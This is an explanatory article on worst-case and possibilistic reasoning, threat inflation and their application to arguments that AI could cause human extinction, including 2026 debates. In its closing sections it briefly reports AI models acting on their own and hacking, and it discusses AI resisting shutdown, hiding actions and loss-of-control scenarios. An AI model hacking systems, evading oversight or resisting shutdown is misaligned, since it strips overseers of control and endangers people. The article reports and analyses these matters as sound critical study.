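# Worst-case and possibilistic reasoning in AI catastrophe arguments

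## What possibilistic reasoning and threat inflation mean

Possibilistic reasoning starts from what could happen and how bad it would be, giving little or no weight to likelihood, while probabilistic reasoning weighs each outcome by how likely it is. People debated the merits of the two approaches long before applying them to artificial intelligence, mostly in discussions of nuclear war, terrorism and industrial accidents. The same debate now extends to whether AI could cause human extinction.

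People who warn that AI could cause human extinction argue that companies may build systems that outperform people at almost every intellectual task, that nobody yet has a reliable way to give such systems the goals their makers intend, and that a system with other goals could kill everyone or take control permanently. Some of them attach a probability to that outcome, while others say only that it could happen. A critic who hears only that it could happen will suspect them of treating it as likely because it is possible, a mistake that scholars of security policy have complained about for decades.

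### Risk and expected loss

In everyday speech a risk is anything that might go wrong, but risk analysts use the word to mean the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, also called the expected loss. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart trace the formula to the mathematician Abraham de Moivre, who set it out in 1711.

In *Terrible Ifs*, defence analyst Benjamin Friedman gives the example of a one percent chance of a $10,000 problem. If a hundred people face it, on average one of them loses $10,000, or $100 per person, so each should pay at most $100 to be rid of the danger. This assumes they can absorb a $10,000 loss. Someone whom the loss would ruin has reason to pay more, which is why sensible people buy house insurance even though the insurer makes a profit on it.

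Multiplying the two numbers instead of adding them can change which risks rank highest. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), Mueller and Stewart describe a scheme that the US Department of Homeland Security often used to decide which sites to protect. Officials gave a site up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the damage an attack would do, and up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack, and added the scores. A dam with scores of 80 and 0 would therefore outrank a bridge with 50 and 20, even if nobody will ever attack the dam. Multiplying the scores would give the dam a risk of zero and rank it below the bridge.

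A probability estimate also needs a time period. Mueller reports in *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, in Issues in Science and Technology, that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein considered a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 that terrorists launch a nuclear or massive biological attack. Sunstein pointed out that this adds up to 1 in 10,000 over ten years and 1 in 5,000 over twenty. All three figures describe the same danger, so readers can compare two people's estimates only if they know the period each one covers.

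### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Writers on AI use several terms for very bad outcomes, with different meanings, so the loss has to be defined as carefully as the probability. Extinction is the death of every human being. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A world in which people live under AI systems they can never again overrule would count, even if nobody had died. In the forecasting studies that supply many of the published numbers, a global catastrophe is an event in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, which is more than 800 million deaths in a population of about eight billion.

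Human extinction is always an existential catastrophe, but a global catastrophe may involve neither extinction nor existential catastrophe. The disaster sociologist Lee Clarke notes in *An Interview with Lee Clarke* that the plague of the 1300s killed a third of Europe's population. European societies survived it. A plague that killed the same share of the world's population within five years would be more than three times the 10% threshold, and could still leave billions of people to rebuild. But permanently losing control to machines might ruin humanity's prospects without mass death.

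A probability for one grade of catastrophe therefore cannot be used as a probability for another. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a global catastrophe from AI this century, a 4% chance of an existential one and a 1% chance of extinction. A newspaper that reported a 10% chance of AI killing everyone would overstate the forecaster's extinction estimate tenfold. The informal term P(doom) can cause the same confusion. It means a person's probability that AI destroys or permanently disempowers humanity, which is closer to existential catastrophe than to extinction. People also often quote their P(doom) without a date.

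### Reasoning from possibilities

Clarke contrasted the two ways of thinking in *Worst Cases* (2005), a book on how people imagine disaster. In his own summary, worst-case thinking "emphasizes consequences over probabilities". Someone thinking this way considers what would happen if the power grid went down for six months, and focuses less on how likely that is. His plainest illustration, from the interview, is air travel. Passengers board because they know that crashes are extremely rare, but they also know what follows if the aircraft gets into serious trouble at thirty thousand feet.

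Reasoning from possibilities is not wrong in itself. A naval architect can decide that a ship should carry lifeboats by asking what would happen if the hull flooded, without knowing the odds of a collision. The mistake is to draw a conclusion about how likely a disaster is, or how much to spend on preventing it, from an argument with no premise about likelihood.

### Three moves that people run together

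One such move is to treat something possible as likely. A daughter is an hour late home and her phone goes straight to voicemail. Her father pictures a car crash and within ten minutes believes there has been one. Nothing he knows rules it out, but his belief is a mistake because flat batteries and missed buses explain most evenings like this. The sociologist Frank Furedi, a critic of possibilistic thinking, describes the same error across a whole society in *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*, where he writes that people frequently equate what can go wrong with what is likely to happen. The error is easy to make about long chains of events, because a story in which every step is possible feels as if it might well come true. But in Mueller's calculation for a terrorist atomic bomb, with twenty hurdles and even odds at each, the chance of clearing them all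 is below one in a million.

Another mistake is to treat an unlikely outcome as certain. Suppose a homeowner accepts a surveyor's estimate that her cellar has a one percent chance of flooding this year, with $10,000 of damage if it does, and then pays $9,000 for a year's flood cover. She has the odds right, but that price would make sense only if she knew the flood was coming. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Worst-Case Thinking*, describes people who imagine the worst possible outcome and then act "as if it were a certainty". The one percent doctrine, a rule attributed to the former US vice-president Dick Cheney, made this the policy for terrorists with weapons of mass destruction.

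Whether it is a mistake to act as if an unlikely harm will happen depends on how much money or effort the precaution takes. A driver who fastens a seat belt acts as if a crash were coming, but this is reasonable because it takes only a second. To show that someone has overreacted to a small chance, a critic has to say how much money or effort the reaction took and what else it could have been used for.

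The third move goes from "cannot be ruled out" to "must be prevented". Suppose a head teacher cancels a trip to the beach because nobody can guarantee that no child will drown. She has not estimated the odds of a drowning, so she has not overestimated them. Instead, she requires the people who want the trip to prove that an accident is impossible, which no one can do. Schneier calls this logic flawed and points out that it can support any position or its opposite. It can be used to argue against building a nuclear power station because it could melt down, and for building it because the country could run short of power without it.

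Friedman makes the same point with asbestos. It is harmless when sealed inside a wall, while removing it is expensive and creates new cancer risks, so a rule against all possible harm forbids both leaving it and removing it. He is referring to the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a possible harm before the evidence is complete. Mueller and Stewart's working definition of the principle is less extreme than the head teacher's rule, because it calls for action once there is evidence that harm may occur, and being unable to rule out harm is not enough.

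The slide from possible to probable means treating an outcome as likely, or acting as if it were certain, when someone has shown only that it is possible. The father does this. The homeowner does not quite, because she has a real estimate and only fails to multiply, but she would be doing it if all she knew was that cellars can flood. Either error can come from what Sunstein calls "probability neglect", the tendency to focus on a bad outcome and lose sight of how unlikely it is when emotions are strongly engaged.

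The moves are worth distinguishing because each needs a different reply. The father needs to know how often late daughters turn out to have crashed. The homeowner needs only arithmetic. The head teacher needs someone to ask what chance of an accident she would accept, and what the children lose by staying at school. Someone who argues for a twenty percent chance of AI catastrophe may have the number badly wrong, but a critic can't fairly accuse them of confusing the possible with the likely without showing that the number rests only on a story that could come true.

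### Threat inflation

Security scholars call the exaggeration of danger "threat inflation". Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define it as an attempt by elites to raise concern beyond "the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". This definition is hard to apply because a critic must know what a disinterested analyst would have concluded from the evidence available at the time. The editors concede that several contributors to the volume find the definition imperfect.

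Realist scholars, who explain what states do largely by their insecurity, argue that most apparent threat inflation is a disagreement about how probable or serious the worst case is. In their view, leaders cannot read their rivals' intentions, so they prepare for the worst, and the exaggeration becomes visible only in hindsight. Others put more weight on mental shortcuts, national identity, or the careers and budgets that depend on a frightened public. Several of these explanations allow the people who inflate a threat to be entirely sincere, so accusing someone of threat inflation is not the same as accusing them of lying.

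The idea of threat inflation grew out of the Cold War. Mueller argues in *Simplicity and Spook* (2005) that the United States has commonly exaggerated foreign threats since at least 1945. In the late 1950s, for example, John F. Kennedy and other politicians charged that the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in long-range missiles. This "missile gap" was actually in America's favour, and the Cato Institute's *High Anxiety* recounts that Kennedy went on with his build-up even after officials told him so in classified briefings. (Cato is a think tank that wants a more restrained American foreign policy, and it tells the history with that aim.) The term "threat inflation" came into popular use only after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Thrall and Cramer describe how the Bush administration then argued with great certainty for a war against Iraq on very little hard evidence. More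 recently, Rosenberg's *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (2025) examines persuasion by fear in American debates about China and climate change.

Governments also underestimate threats. In *The Dangers of Alarmism* (2015), Mueller grants that the democracies underestimated Hitler's Germany before the Second World War, and he suspects that the memory of this mistake contributed to the exaggeration of later threats.

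Threat inflation and possibilistic reasoning can each occur without the other. The missile gap was a false claim about how many missiles existed, and it did not depend on an appeal to bare possibility. A person can also think hard about a worst case without exaggerating it. An AI warning is therefore not inflated merely because it gives no probability, and it may still be inflated if it gives one that is too high.

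### Where Clarke and Mueller differ

Clarke used "possibilistic" for a way of thinking he recommends, but later writers used the word critically. Furedi quoted Clarke in order to disagree with him, Schneier quoted Furedi with approval, and Mueller and Stewart then quoted Schneier's complaint that society was giving up probabilistic thinking for the possibilistic kind. Readers who meet the word in Mueller's work could easily take it for a term of abuse and assume that Clarke is Mueller's ally.

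Clarke wants possibilistic thinking to complement probabilistic thinking, because large disasters are too few and too irregular to give analysts a meaningful probability distribution. In an interview he speaks of using one kind of thinking to "balance" the other, and in *Possibilistic Thinking* (2008) he proposes an approach that highlights consequences "while not ignoring their likelihood of occurrence". He emphasizes consequences more in his 2005 book than in the article, but he doesn't reject probability in either.

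Mueller accepts that we must be concerned about rare catastrophes even when their probability is small, and that efforts to reduce it further may be justified. He attacks worst-case thinking because he believes officials use it to avoid estimating likelihood, and then base their spending on the worst case. Clarke, by contrast, was surprised by how badly officials had failed to imagine Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005 much as engineers had predicted.

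## Why security scholars distrust worst-case thinking

Mueller's criticism of worst-case thinking grew out of a decade of American counterterrorism spending. Between 2001 and 2011, extra domestic security cost the United States more than a trillion dollars, including indirect costs such as passengers' time in airport queues but excluding the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In their 2011 article, Mueller and Stewart asked whether the extra safety was worth the money. They concluded that officials could not know, because officials had hardly ever estimated how likely an attack was.

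### Five ways to leave out likelihood

Mueller and Stewart describe five "stratagems" that let officials justify spending without estimating the probability of an attack. The most familiar is to dwell on the worst case. Officials talked about a nuclear bomb in midtown Manhattan, and fear of such an attack helped justify spending that went mostly on protection against far smaller ones, such as explosions set off by lone amateurs.

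Officials also added likelihood to losses when they should have multiplied them. Likelihood counted for only 20 of the 100 points, so the difference between an attack that would never happen and one that certainly would mattered less than a 25-point difference in vulnerability and damage. As a result, a dam that nobody would ever attack outranks the bridge in the previous section and gets the guards, although guarding it prevents nothing.

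Ranking sites by risk, without estimating how large any of the risks is, has a similar effect. New York is more likely than Columbus, Ohio, to suffer a terrorist attack. Mueller and Stewart point out that it is also more likely to suffer a tsunami, and that a city would want to know how likely a tsunami is before spending heavily on tsunami defences. An official can use a ranking to decide which site to protect first, but not to decide whether protecting any of them is worth the money.

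The other two stratagems are to exaggerate the importance of the targets and the threat from the enemy. Nearly half of federal homeland security spending went on "critical infrastructure" and "key resources". The government defined the first as infrastructure whose loss would have a "debilitating" effect on the country, and the second as resources essential to the "minimal operations" of the economy or government. But when the attacks of September 11, 2001 destroyed several large commercial buildings, the economy and the government kept operating well above any minimum level.

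The Department of Homeland Security's 2009 plan for protecting infrastructure described the "terrorist adversary" in two paragraphs, using words like "relentless", "patient" and "flexible". In *The Terrorism Delusion* (2012), Mueller and Stewart compared that description with the fifty Islamist plots against American targets that had come to light since September 2001. By their classification, only seven of the fifty led to an attempted or completed attack, and those seven killed sixteen people. In almost half of the fifty, an informant or undercover officer had done much to create the plot.

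Mueller finds the same habit in the Cold War. In 1950 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff were convinced that the Soviet Union was using the war in Korea to draw troops away from Europe before a general attack there. In 1960 the CIA projected that the Soviet economy might be three times the size of the American one by 2000. The attack never came, and by 2000 the Soviet Union no longer existed. Such examples show that experts with access to secret intelligence can badly overestimate a threat. They can't show how often alarm is wrong, because Mueller was collecting exaggerations.

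### What a likelihood estimate would have changed

Mueller and Stewart searched the department's reports for numbers and found one published estimate of how much a security measure had reduced risk. The reports gave no estimate of the likelihood of an attack, only words such as "high", "imminent" and "persistent". A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, studied the same question for nearly two years at Congress's request. In 2010 it reported that readers should place "only low confidence" in most of the department's risk analyses other than those for natural disasters. It also criticized officials for trusting highly uncertain numbers.

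The department sometimes declined to compare costs and benefits when asked. Congress's auditors asked for such a comparison of the plan to scan every shipping container bound for the United States. Officials agreed that it would be useful but said it would burden the agency's resources. Mueller and Stewart think a few skilled analysts could have done it in a year or less.

Mueller and Stewart then calculated what it would take for the extra security spending to break even. They take the yearly benefit of a security measure to be the probability of a successful attack without it, multiplied by the losses from the attack and by the share of the risk that the measure removes. Governments were spending about $75 billion a year more than in 2001, and Mueller and Stewart assumed, meaning to be generous, that this money removed 45% of the risk. Dividing the $75 billion by the losses from one attack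 and by 0.45 gives the number of attacks that would have had to succeed each year without the extra spending for it to break even.

| Losses from one attack | Comparable event | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | High estimate for a small bombing | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | | 167 a year |
| $5 billion | London bombings of 2005 (upper estimate) | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | September 11, 2001 | About 1 a year |
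| $5 trillion | Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal | 1 in 30 years |

For attacks like the attempted car bombing of Times Square in 2010, which they place near the top of the table, the country would have needed to face more than four a day.

The bottom row matters most for arguments about extinction. On Mueller and Stewart's figures, a 10% yearly chance of the Grand Central bomb would have made the spending worth $150 billion a year more than it cost. Their method can therefore justify enormous spending against a fairly unlikely worst case if the loss is large enough, but somebody has to state the probability and defend it. Mueller and Stewart add that a person who really expects a nuclear attack should pay for measures against nuclear attacks, not for tens of billions of dollars' worth of general protection.

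The case for doing these sums is partly moral, because money spent on one danger can't be spent on another. Mueller and Stewart cite a group of economists who calculated that $2 billion spent on immunisation and nutrition in poor countries could save more than 1.5 million lives. Precautions can also cause deaths. They mention an estimate that airport security led to 500 or more extra road deaths a year because people drove short distances instead of flying.

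Politicians nevertheless have good reason to go on preparing for the worst. The journalist James Fallows, whom Mueller and Stewart quote, observes that someone who backs extravagant precautions can never be proved wrong. If no attack comes, they can say the precautions worked, and if one does, they can say the country needs more of them. A politician who wanted to spend less would get the blame for any later attack. These incentives apply to sincere officials as much as to cynical ones.

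### Ignorance as a reason to act

In their 2011 article, Mueller and Stewart took the phrase "possibilistic thinking" from Schneier. Schneier's *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010) begins with a conference where a moderator asked a panel of experts for their nightmare scenarios. The experts described huge attacks on the power grid and the financial system. Schneier's own nightmare was that people would keep talking about their nightmare scenarios.

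Schneier's most serious objection is that worst-case thinking "validates ignorance". Normally, people who know little about a danger have a reason to find out more before they act. Someone reasoning from worst cases can instead imagine what might happen and treat that as grounds for action. His example is Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary during the invasion of Iraq, who said that "the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence".

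Rumsfeld's remark is true only when nobody has made a competent search. Suppose inspectors think there is a 50% chance that a country has hidden weapons, and that a search would have an 80% chance of finding any that exist. The search finds nothing. Beforehand, there was a 10% chance that the country had weapons and the search would miss them (20% of 50%), and a 50% chance that there were no weapons to find. The probability that the country has weapons is now 10 out of 60, or about 17%. A government that still plans for the worst case exactly as before is ignoring what the inspectors learned.

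Furedi believes this way of thinking spread because Western societies have lost confidence in their ability to know things, and increasingly treat the future as unknowable as well as unknown. If nobody can calculate the odds, asking for them looks naive or even irresponsible, and officials fall back on intuition. He quotes a risk manager for the US Office of Homeland Security whose answer to wholly unforeseen dangers was to hold back a ten percent reserve.

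Precaution sounds timid, but Furedi argues that it can make governments aggressive. In 2002 President George W. Bush said of Iraq that America "cannot wait for the final proof", and his administration's security strategy held that the greater the threat, the greater the risk of doing nothing. On that reasoning a sufficiently frightening threat needs very little evidence behind it. (The invasion had frightening possibilities of its own, and critics of worst-case thinking make much of the fact that worst cases lie on both sides of a decision.)

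Furedi's other long example is the millennium bug, the fear that computers would mistake the year 2000 for 1900 and that banks, power stations and air traffic control would fail. He presents it as a scare that possibilistic thinking created. It is a weaker example than Iraq because companies and governments had spent heavily on repairing their software beforehand, so the quiet New Year's Eve could mean either that the danger was imaginary or that the repairs had worked.

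Furedi is more persuasive in his reply to Clarke, who wrote that risks look safe when we imagine the future in terms of probabilities. Furedi calls this view simplistic, and he is right, because a probability can be alarming, as when a doctor tells a patient that an operation carries a one in five chance of death.

Both writers rely on revealing quotations from politicians and campaigners. Neither measures how often or how badly ordinary people neglect likelihood, though psychologists have tried to.

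### Fear and insensitivity to odds

Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that frightened people go beyond caution and disregard how likely a harm is. A risk-averse person might reasonably pay $100 to eliminate a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $900, though the expected loss is only 90 cents. But if they would also pay $100 to eliminate a 1 in 100,000 chance of the same loss, they are disregarding the probability.

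His main evidence is an experiment that the psychologists Rottenstreich and Hsee reported in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked people to imagine an experiment in which they might receive a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. Other participants imagined a possible $20 penalty instead. In each version, some people were told that the chance of the bad outcome was 1% and others that it was 99%.

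*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) reports the median amounts people would pay. They would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of the $20 penalty and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. The expected losses were 20 cents and $19.80, so they overpaid to avoid the small chance but clearly responded to the odds. They would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. If avoiding an almost certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about ten cents.

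The gap is striking, but the study's design explains some of it. Each participant saw only one probability, so no individual said that a 1% chance was nearly as bad as a 99% chance, and the sums were imaginary. Sunstein accepts that large differences in probability often do affect behaviour, and that people pay more attention to the odds when they can see what they would give up to take a precaution. He also thinks people can neglect probability in the other direction, treating some real dangers as if they did not exist.

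Zeckhauser and Sunstein tested the idea on a danger closer to public policy, arsenic in drinking water. They asked law students what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk of either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. Half read only that it was cancer, while the others read that it was "very gruesome and intensely painful". Among students who read the vivid description, the tenfold difference in risk did not affect how much they would pay. The answer sheet's highest option was "$800 or more", so a student who would pay $100 to eliminate the smaller risk could not enter $1,000 for the larger. This may have slightly reduced the difference in reported payments, but it would not by itself have eliminated it.

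The theory behind the shock experiment has not held up well in replication. Rottenstreich and Hsee believed that emotion changes how people weigh probabilities for good outcomes as well as bad ones. In another study from the same article, they asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss, and when there was only a 1% chance of getting it, 70% did. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated this with 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2* and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 51% choosing the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely.

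Klein and colleagues did not repeat the shock experiment, so its result could still be sound. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists their study as the only attempt to replicate any part of *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. Zeckhauser and Sunstein did get a similar result with shocks. They asked how much money people would want for accepting the risk, and the amount did not vary between a 1% chance and certainty. But they already advocated the theory, and their question was different. The evidence that frightened people respond too little to probability is suggestive, but writers on terrorism cite it much more confidently than it warrants.

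### What listeners make of "can"

People may also slide from the possible to the probable without strong emotion, through the ordinary use of words. Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, told people how a quantity varied and asked them to complete sentences about it. When laptop batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours, but that it *can* last 3.5. They used "can" for the top of the range, which batteries rarely reach, and they did the same for unpleasant outcomes.

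In a further experiment, Teigen and Filkuková found that people took "can" in such sentences to mean that an outcome was possible, but also to imply that it was probable. A speaker can therefore make a true statement about a rare extreme and leave the audience expecting that outcome. In *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, Filkuková and Teigen found a related effect with cosmetics and medicines. People judged the side effects a product "can" have as more common than its intended benefits.

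These findings have held up better than the theory about emotion. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) lists replications with British, American and Norwegian participants, on subjects from building costs to natural disasters. In one earlier study of climate change, participants chose a sea-level rise of 45 centimetres to complete a sentence about what was "possible", although the figures they were shown gave it a frequency of 10%. The same people then put its chance at 50%. Teigen or Juanchich worked on many of these studies, so the evidence is less independent than the number of studies suggests.

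In most earlier experiments, the researchers supplied the word "can" or "possible" and asked participants only for the number. When Juanchich and colleagues let participants choose both, about 15% picked an extreme outcome, and most predicted the middle, most common value. So people do not generally prefer to talk about extremes, but are drawn to them when using particular words. Participants still overestimated the chance of whatever outcome they had named, even an ordinary one.

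This suggests that someone who says only that AI could kill everyone may leave listeners with a probability that the speaker never gave and might not accept. But the battery study is weak evidence about extinction, because battery life varies along a scale and participants could see how often each value occurred. Extinction either happens or does not, and there are no past frequencies to show an audience.

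### Where the argument needs a base rate

The same difference limits the security scholars' whole case. They tell officials to estimate the likelihood of terrorism, and officials could have done this because terrorism has a base rate, a record of how often such events have happened. From that record, Mueller and Stewart put an American's chance of dying in a terrorist attack at about 1 in 3.5 million a year. That risk would have to be 35 times higher to reach 1 in 100,000, the level at which regulators begin to treat a risk as unacceptable.

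They check this against the insurance market. In 2009 the median premium for terrorism cover on a property worth $303 million was $9,541 a year, which implies a yearly chance of less than 1 in 30,000 that terrorists would destroy it. The federal government was by then reinsuring the industry against terrorism, so the premium may understate the danger somewhat. Even so, two very different methods produced low estimates, and anyone who thought the risk was much higher had specific figures to dispute.

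A record of the past can mislead if conditions change. Mueller and Stewart argue that those who expect a change must show why terrorists would "suddenly get their act together". That demand is fair for a danger with decades of data, but it has much less force against a danger that would be the first of its kind. No AI system has wiped out humanity, but this is weak evidence about systems that outperform people at almost every intellectual task, because people have not yet lived alongside such systems for long.

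Mueller and Stewart come close to conceding this in a footnote, where they write that probabilistic methods are not always appropriate for a "new hazard" and that analysts may have to draw on expert opinion and imagined scenarios. Sunstein concedes more, also in a footnote. He distinguishes risk, where people can assign probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot, and writes that under uncertainty people "might do well to focus on the worst case". That would mean following maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. His charge of probability neglect applies only when people can assign probabilities.

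A risk can sometimes be estimated without a base rate. Mueller had no past attacks to count when he estimated the chance of a terrorist atomic bomb, so he based his figure on the odds he chose for each of the twenty hurdles. A critic of the figure has to dispute those odds.

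## The charge that AI extinction warnings rest on possibility alone

Critics say that warnings about AI repeat a mistake that Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science, identified in discussions of nanotechnology. In the mid-2000s, ethicists were debating who should have a right to indefinitely long lives or entirely new senses, although no scientist knew how to provide either. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) argued that they had talked themselves into treating these technologies as if they were on the way.

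Nordmann defines an "if-and-then" statement as one that starts with a technology that might one day exist and ends with a consequence that people must deal with now. His clearest example is about ageing. It is reasonable to say that if doctors could ever stop people ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But he found enthusiasts shortening this to the claim that anyone who doubts the research is already complicit in murder, however small its chance of success. He also cited writers on AI who argued that because machines might come to act more independently, legislators needed to change the criminal law to hold machines responsible.

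An argument of the same form about extinction might run:

1. If companies build an AI that outperforms people at almost everything, people could lose control of it.
2. If people lose control of such an AI, it could kill everyone.
3. Governments must therefore make preventing extinction from AI a priority now.

The conclusion drops the "if" that both premises start with. Suppose that building the AI, losing control of it and dying as a result each have a 90% chance once the step before has happened. Extinction is then about 73% likely. If each step has a 1% chance, the chance of extinction is one in a million. The premises are true in both cases, so a government cannot use them to work out which case it faces. Reaching the conclusion requires either a claim about how likely the steps are and what prevention would cost, or a rule that governments must prevent whatever they cannot rule out.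 Nordmann complains that people add neither and start treating the possible as probable without noticing.

In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that anyone who imagined the world of 2050 without human-level AI was making "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann read this as saying that we should take seriously whatever we can't prove impossible, and compared it to creationists demanding absolute proof from biologists. That is harsh, because Bostrom concluded only that it was important to consider the possibility, which takes little effort. Nordmann's own judgement that human-level AI "remains incredible" was also a claim about likelihood, and it has held up much less well than Bostrom's.

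Nordmann accepted some kinds of thinking about the future. He contrasted the if-and-then with global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it. He also suggested testing whether an extrapolation is reasonable by asking if anyone is already funding research based on it. Superintelligence, meaning an AI better than people at almost any intellectual task, now passes this test easily, because leading AI companies are openly trying to build it. Critics therefore have actual research programmes to examine and can't dismiss the subject as science fiction, though this doesn't make extinction likely.

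### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

In May 2023 prominent AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority". Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other researchers replied that July in the magazine Noema with *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They accepted that a superintelligent AI could in theory kill everyone, but called this "an extremely unlikely scenario".

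Richards and colleagues compared the case for making AI extinction a priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the bare possibility of hell outweighs everything else in a person's life. In effect, they accuse their opponents of concluding that extinction must be prevented merely because it cannot be ruled out. They point out that governments can pass only so many laws a year, and that societies spend little on deflecting asteroids because a large impact is improbable.

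"Extremely unlikely" is a claim about probability, though they attach no number or date to it. They support it with past cases of one species driving another extinct, which they attribute to competition for resources, hunting, or changes to the environment. They argue that AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and networks. A superintelligent AI would presumably realise this and keep people alive, at least until machines could run the mines, power stations, factories and shipping by themselves. Robotics is advancing too slowly for that to happen soon. An AI could not kill people on a large scale with weapons of mass destruction unless it controlled some. Each of these developments would be a "checkpoint" at which people could see the danger growing and step in.

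This argument is about likelihood, and it gives good reason to doubt that a superintelligent AI would choose to wipe out humanity while it still needed human workers. It is much weaker over the longer run, since the dependence ends if companies automate those industries. Even an AI that needed some workers would not need all eight billion people. The argument also assumes that the AI cares about its own survival. A system that released a deadly virus while pursuing a badly specified goal might kill its makers and lose its power supply as a result.

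One of their examples counts against them. To show that intelligence does not decide which species survives, they mention that the spread of plants in the Late Devonian probably helped kill off three-quarters of all species. But the plants did this by changing the atmosphere, without preying on other species or intending harm, so AI's lack of hostility toward us is not very reassuring.

In 2023, Richards and colleagues described AI models as easily fooled and prone to logical errors. That is less true of current models, but they set those weaknesses aside for the sake of argument, so their conclusion hardly depends on them. Their point about physical dependence still holds, because people still build the data centres and keep them running. The checkpoints that involve giving an AI access to something look much weaker, because an AI that can break into a computer system does not need anyone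 to grant it access. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in July that their models had acted on their own, and that the Anthropic cases involved hacking by three models.

That is still a long way from extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would need to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting attempts to shut them down.

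### Replies to the warnings of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, posted that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". The post had over 150 million views when Forlini (2026) wrote about it in Fortune two days later. Two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and that this could happen in the next few years. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

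Marks's statement gives no probability, so a critic can fairly ask how likely "could" is. Hubinger names an outcome, a period and a minimum probability, and others in his field do the same. Axios's *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the public's alarm at learning that week that leading researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. A critic may think these numbers are meaningless, but that is a different objection from saying that the warnings include no probabilities.

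Hubinger's post also undermines an inference in the Noema essay. Richards and colleagues suspected that most AI researchers would not want to halt their work or have governments control it like nuclear weapons research. They inferred that these researchers must, at some level, think extinction is a distant prospect. Hubinger, however, gave his estimate while working at Anthropic.

Sebastian Benthall, who builds software for modelling large social systems, asked on his blog what exactly the risk was supposed to be. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a formula that splits risk into three parts:

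risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

For a flood, the hazard is the chance that it happens, the exposure is the value of the houses in its path, and the vulnerability is the share of that value it would destroy. If a flood has a 1% chance of happening each year and would destroy 30% of the value of houses worth $1 million, the risk is $3,000 a year.

Benthall thinks people who warn about AI have specified only the exposure, which is every human life. In his view, "AI" is too vague to count as a hazard. In one popular story, the direct hazard is an engineered virus that AI helps someone design. Whether such a virus could kill everyone is a question for other sciences, and he thinks AI developers have not answered it. He is therefore accusing people who warn about AI of sliding from possible to probable.

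His demand is most useful when applied to vulnerability. A virus that killed 99% of the world's population would leave about 80 million people alive, so anyone who predicts extinction needs a reason to expect that almost nobody would survive. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) attempts something like the analysis he wants and concludes that "it wouldn't be that easy".

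Benthall is less convincing when he suggests that AI would only hasten a virus that someone was going to invent anyway, and that the answer is better public health and stricter liability. The timing matters a great deal if vaccines and surveillance take years to prepare. Making the work cheaper also lets more people do it. If twenty laboratories could make such a virus today and AI allowed twenty thousand people to make one, the hazard would be far greater, even though the virus was already feasible.

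The formula is also harder to apply to an opponent than to a flood, because an AI that wanted to harm people could pick whatever they were least prepared for. The hazard would then depend on the vulnerability, and an analyst who estimated the two separately would miss that.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist, is angrier and more specific. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that Hubinger's "AI" really means one kind of software agent. An ordinary agent is a program that describes its goal to a language model, asks what to do next, carries out the answer and repeats. The dangerous kind also has hacking tools, a model without the usual safeguards, few limits on what it may do, and permission to run unsupervised for days. Newport thinks companies could stop developing such agents with almost no loss of projected revenue. Benthall agrees that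 this describes the hazard better, but asks how long an agent must run, and how dangerous its tools must be, to count as the dangerous kind.

Newport mainly accuses these people of recklessness, because they say they may be building something that could kill everyone and then carry on. He also comes close to accusing them of treating the merely possible as likely, since he does not believe that agents based on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He gives no probability for this, but argues that the models' abilities are "more jagged and limited" than most people realise, meaning that they are very good at some tasks and poor at others.

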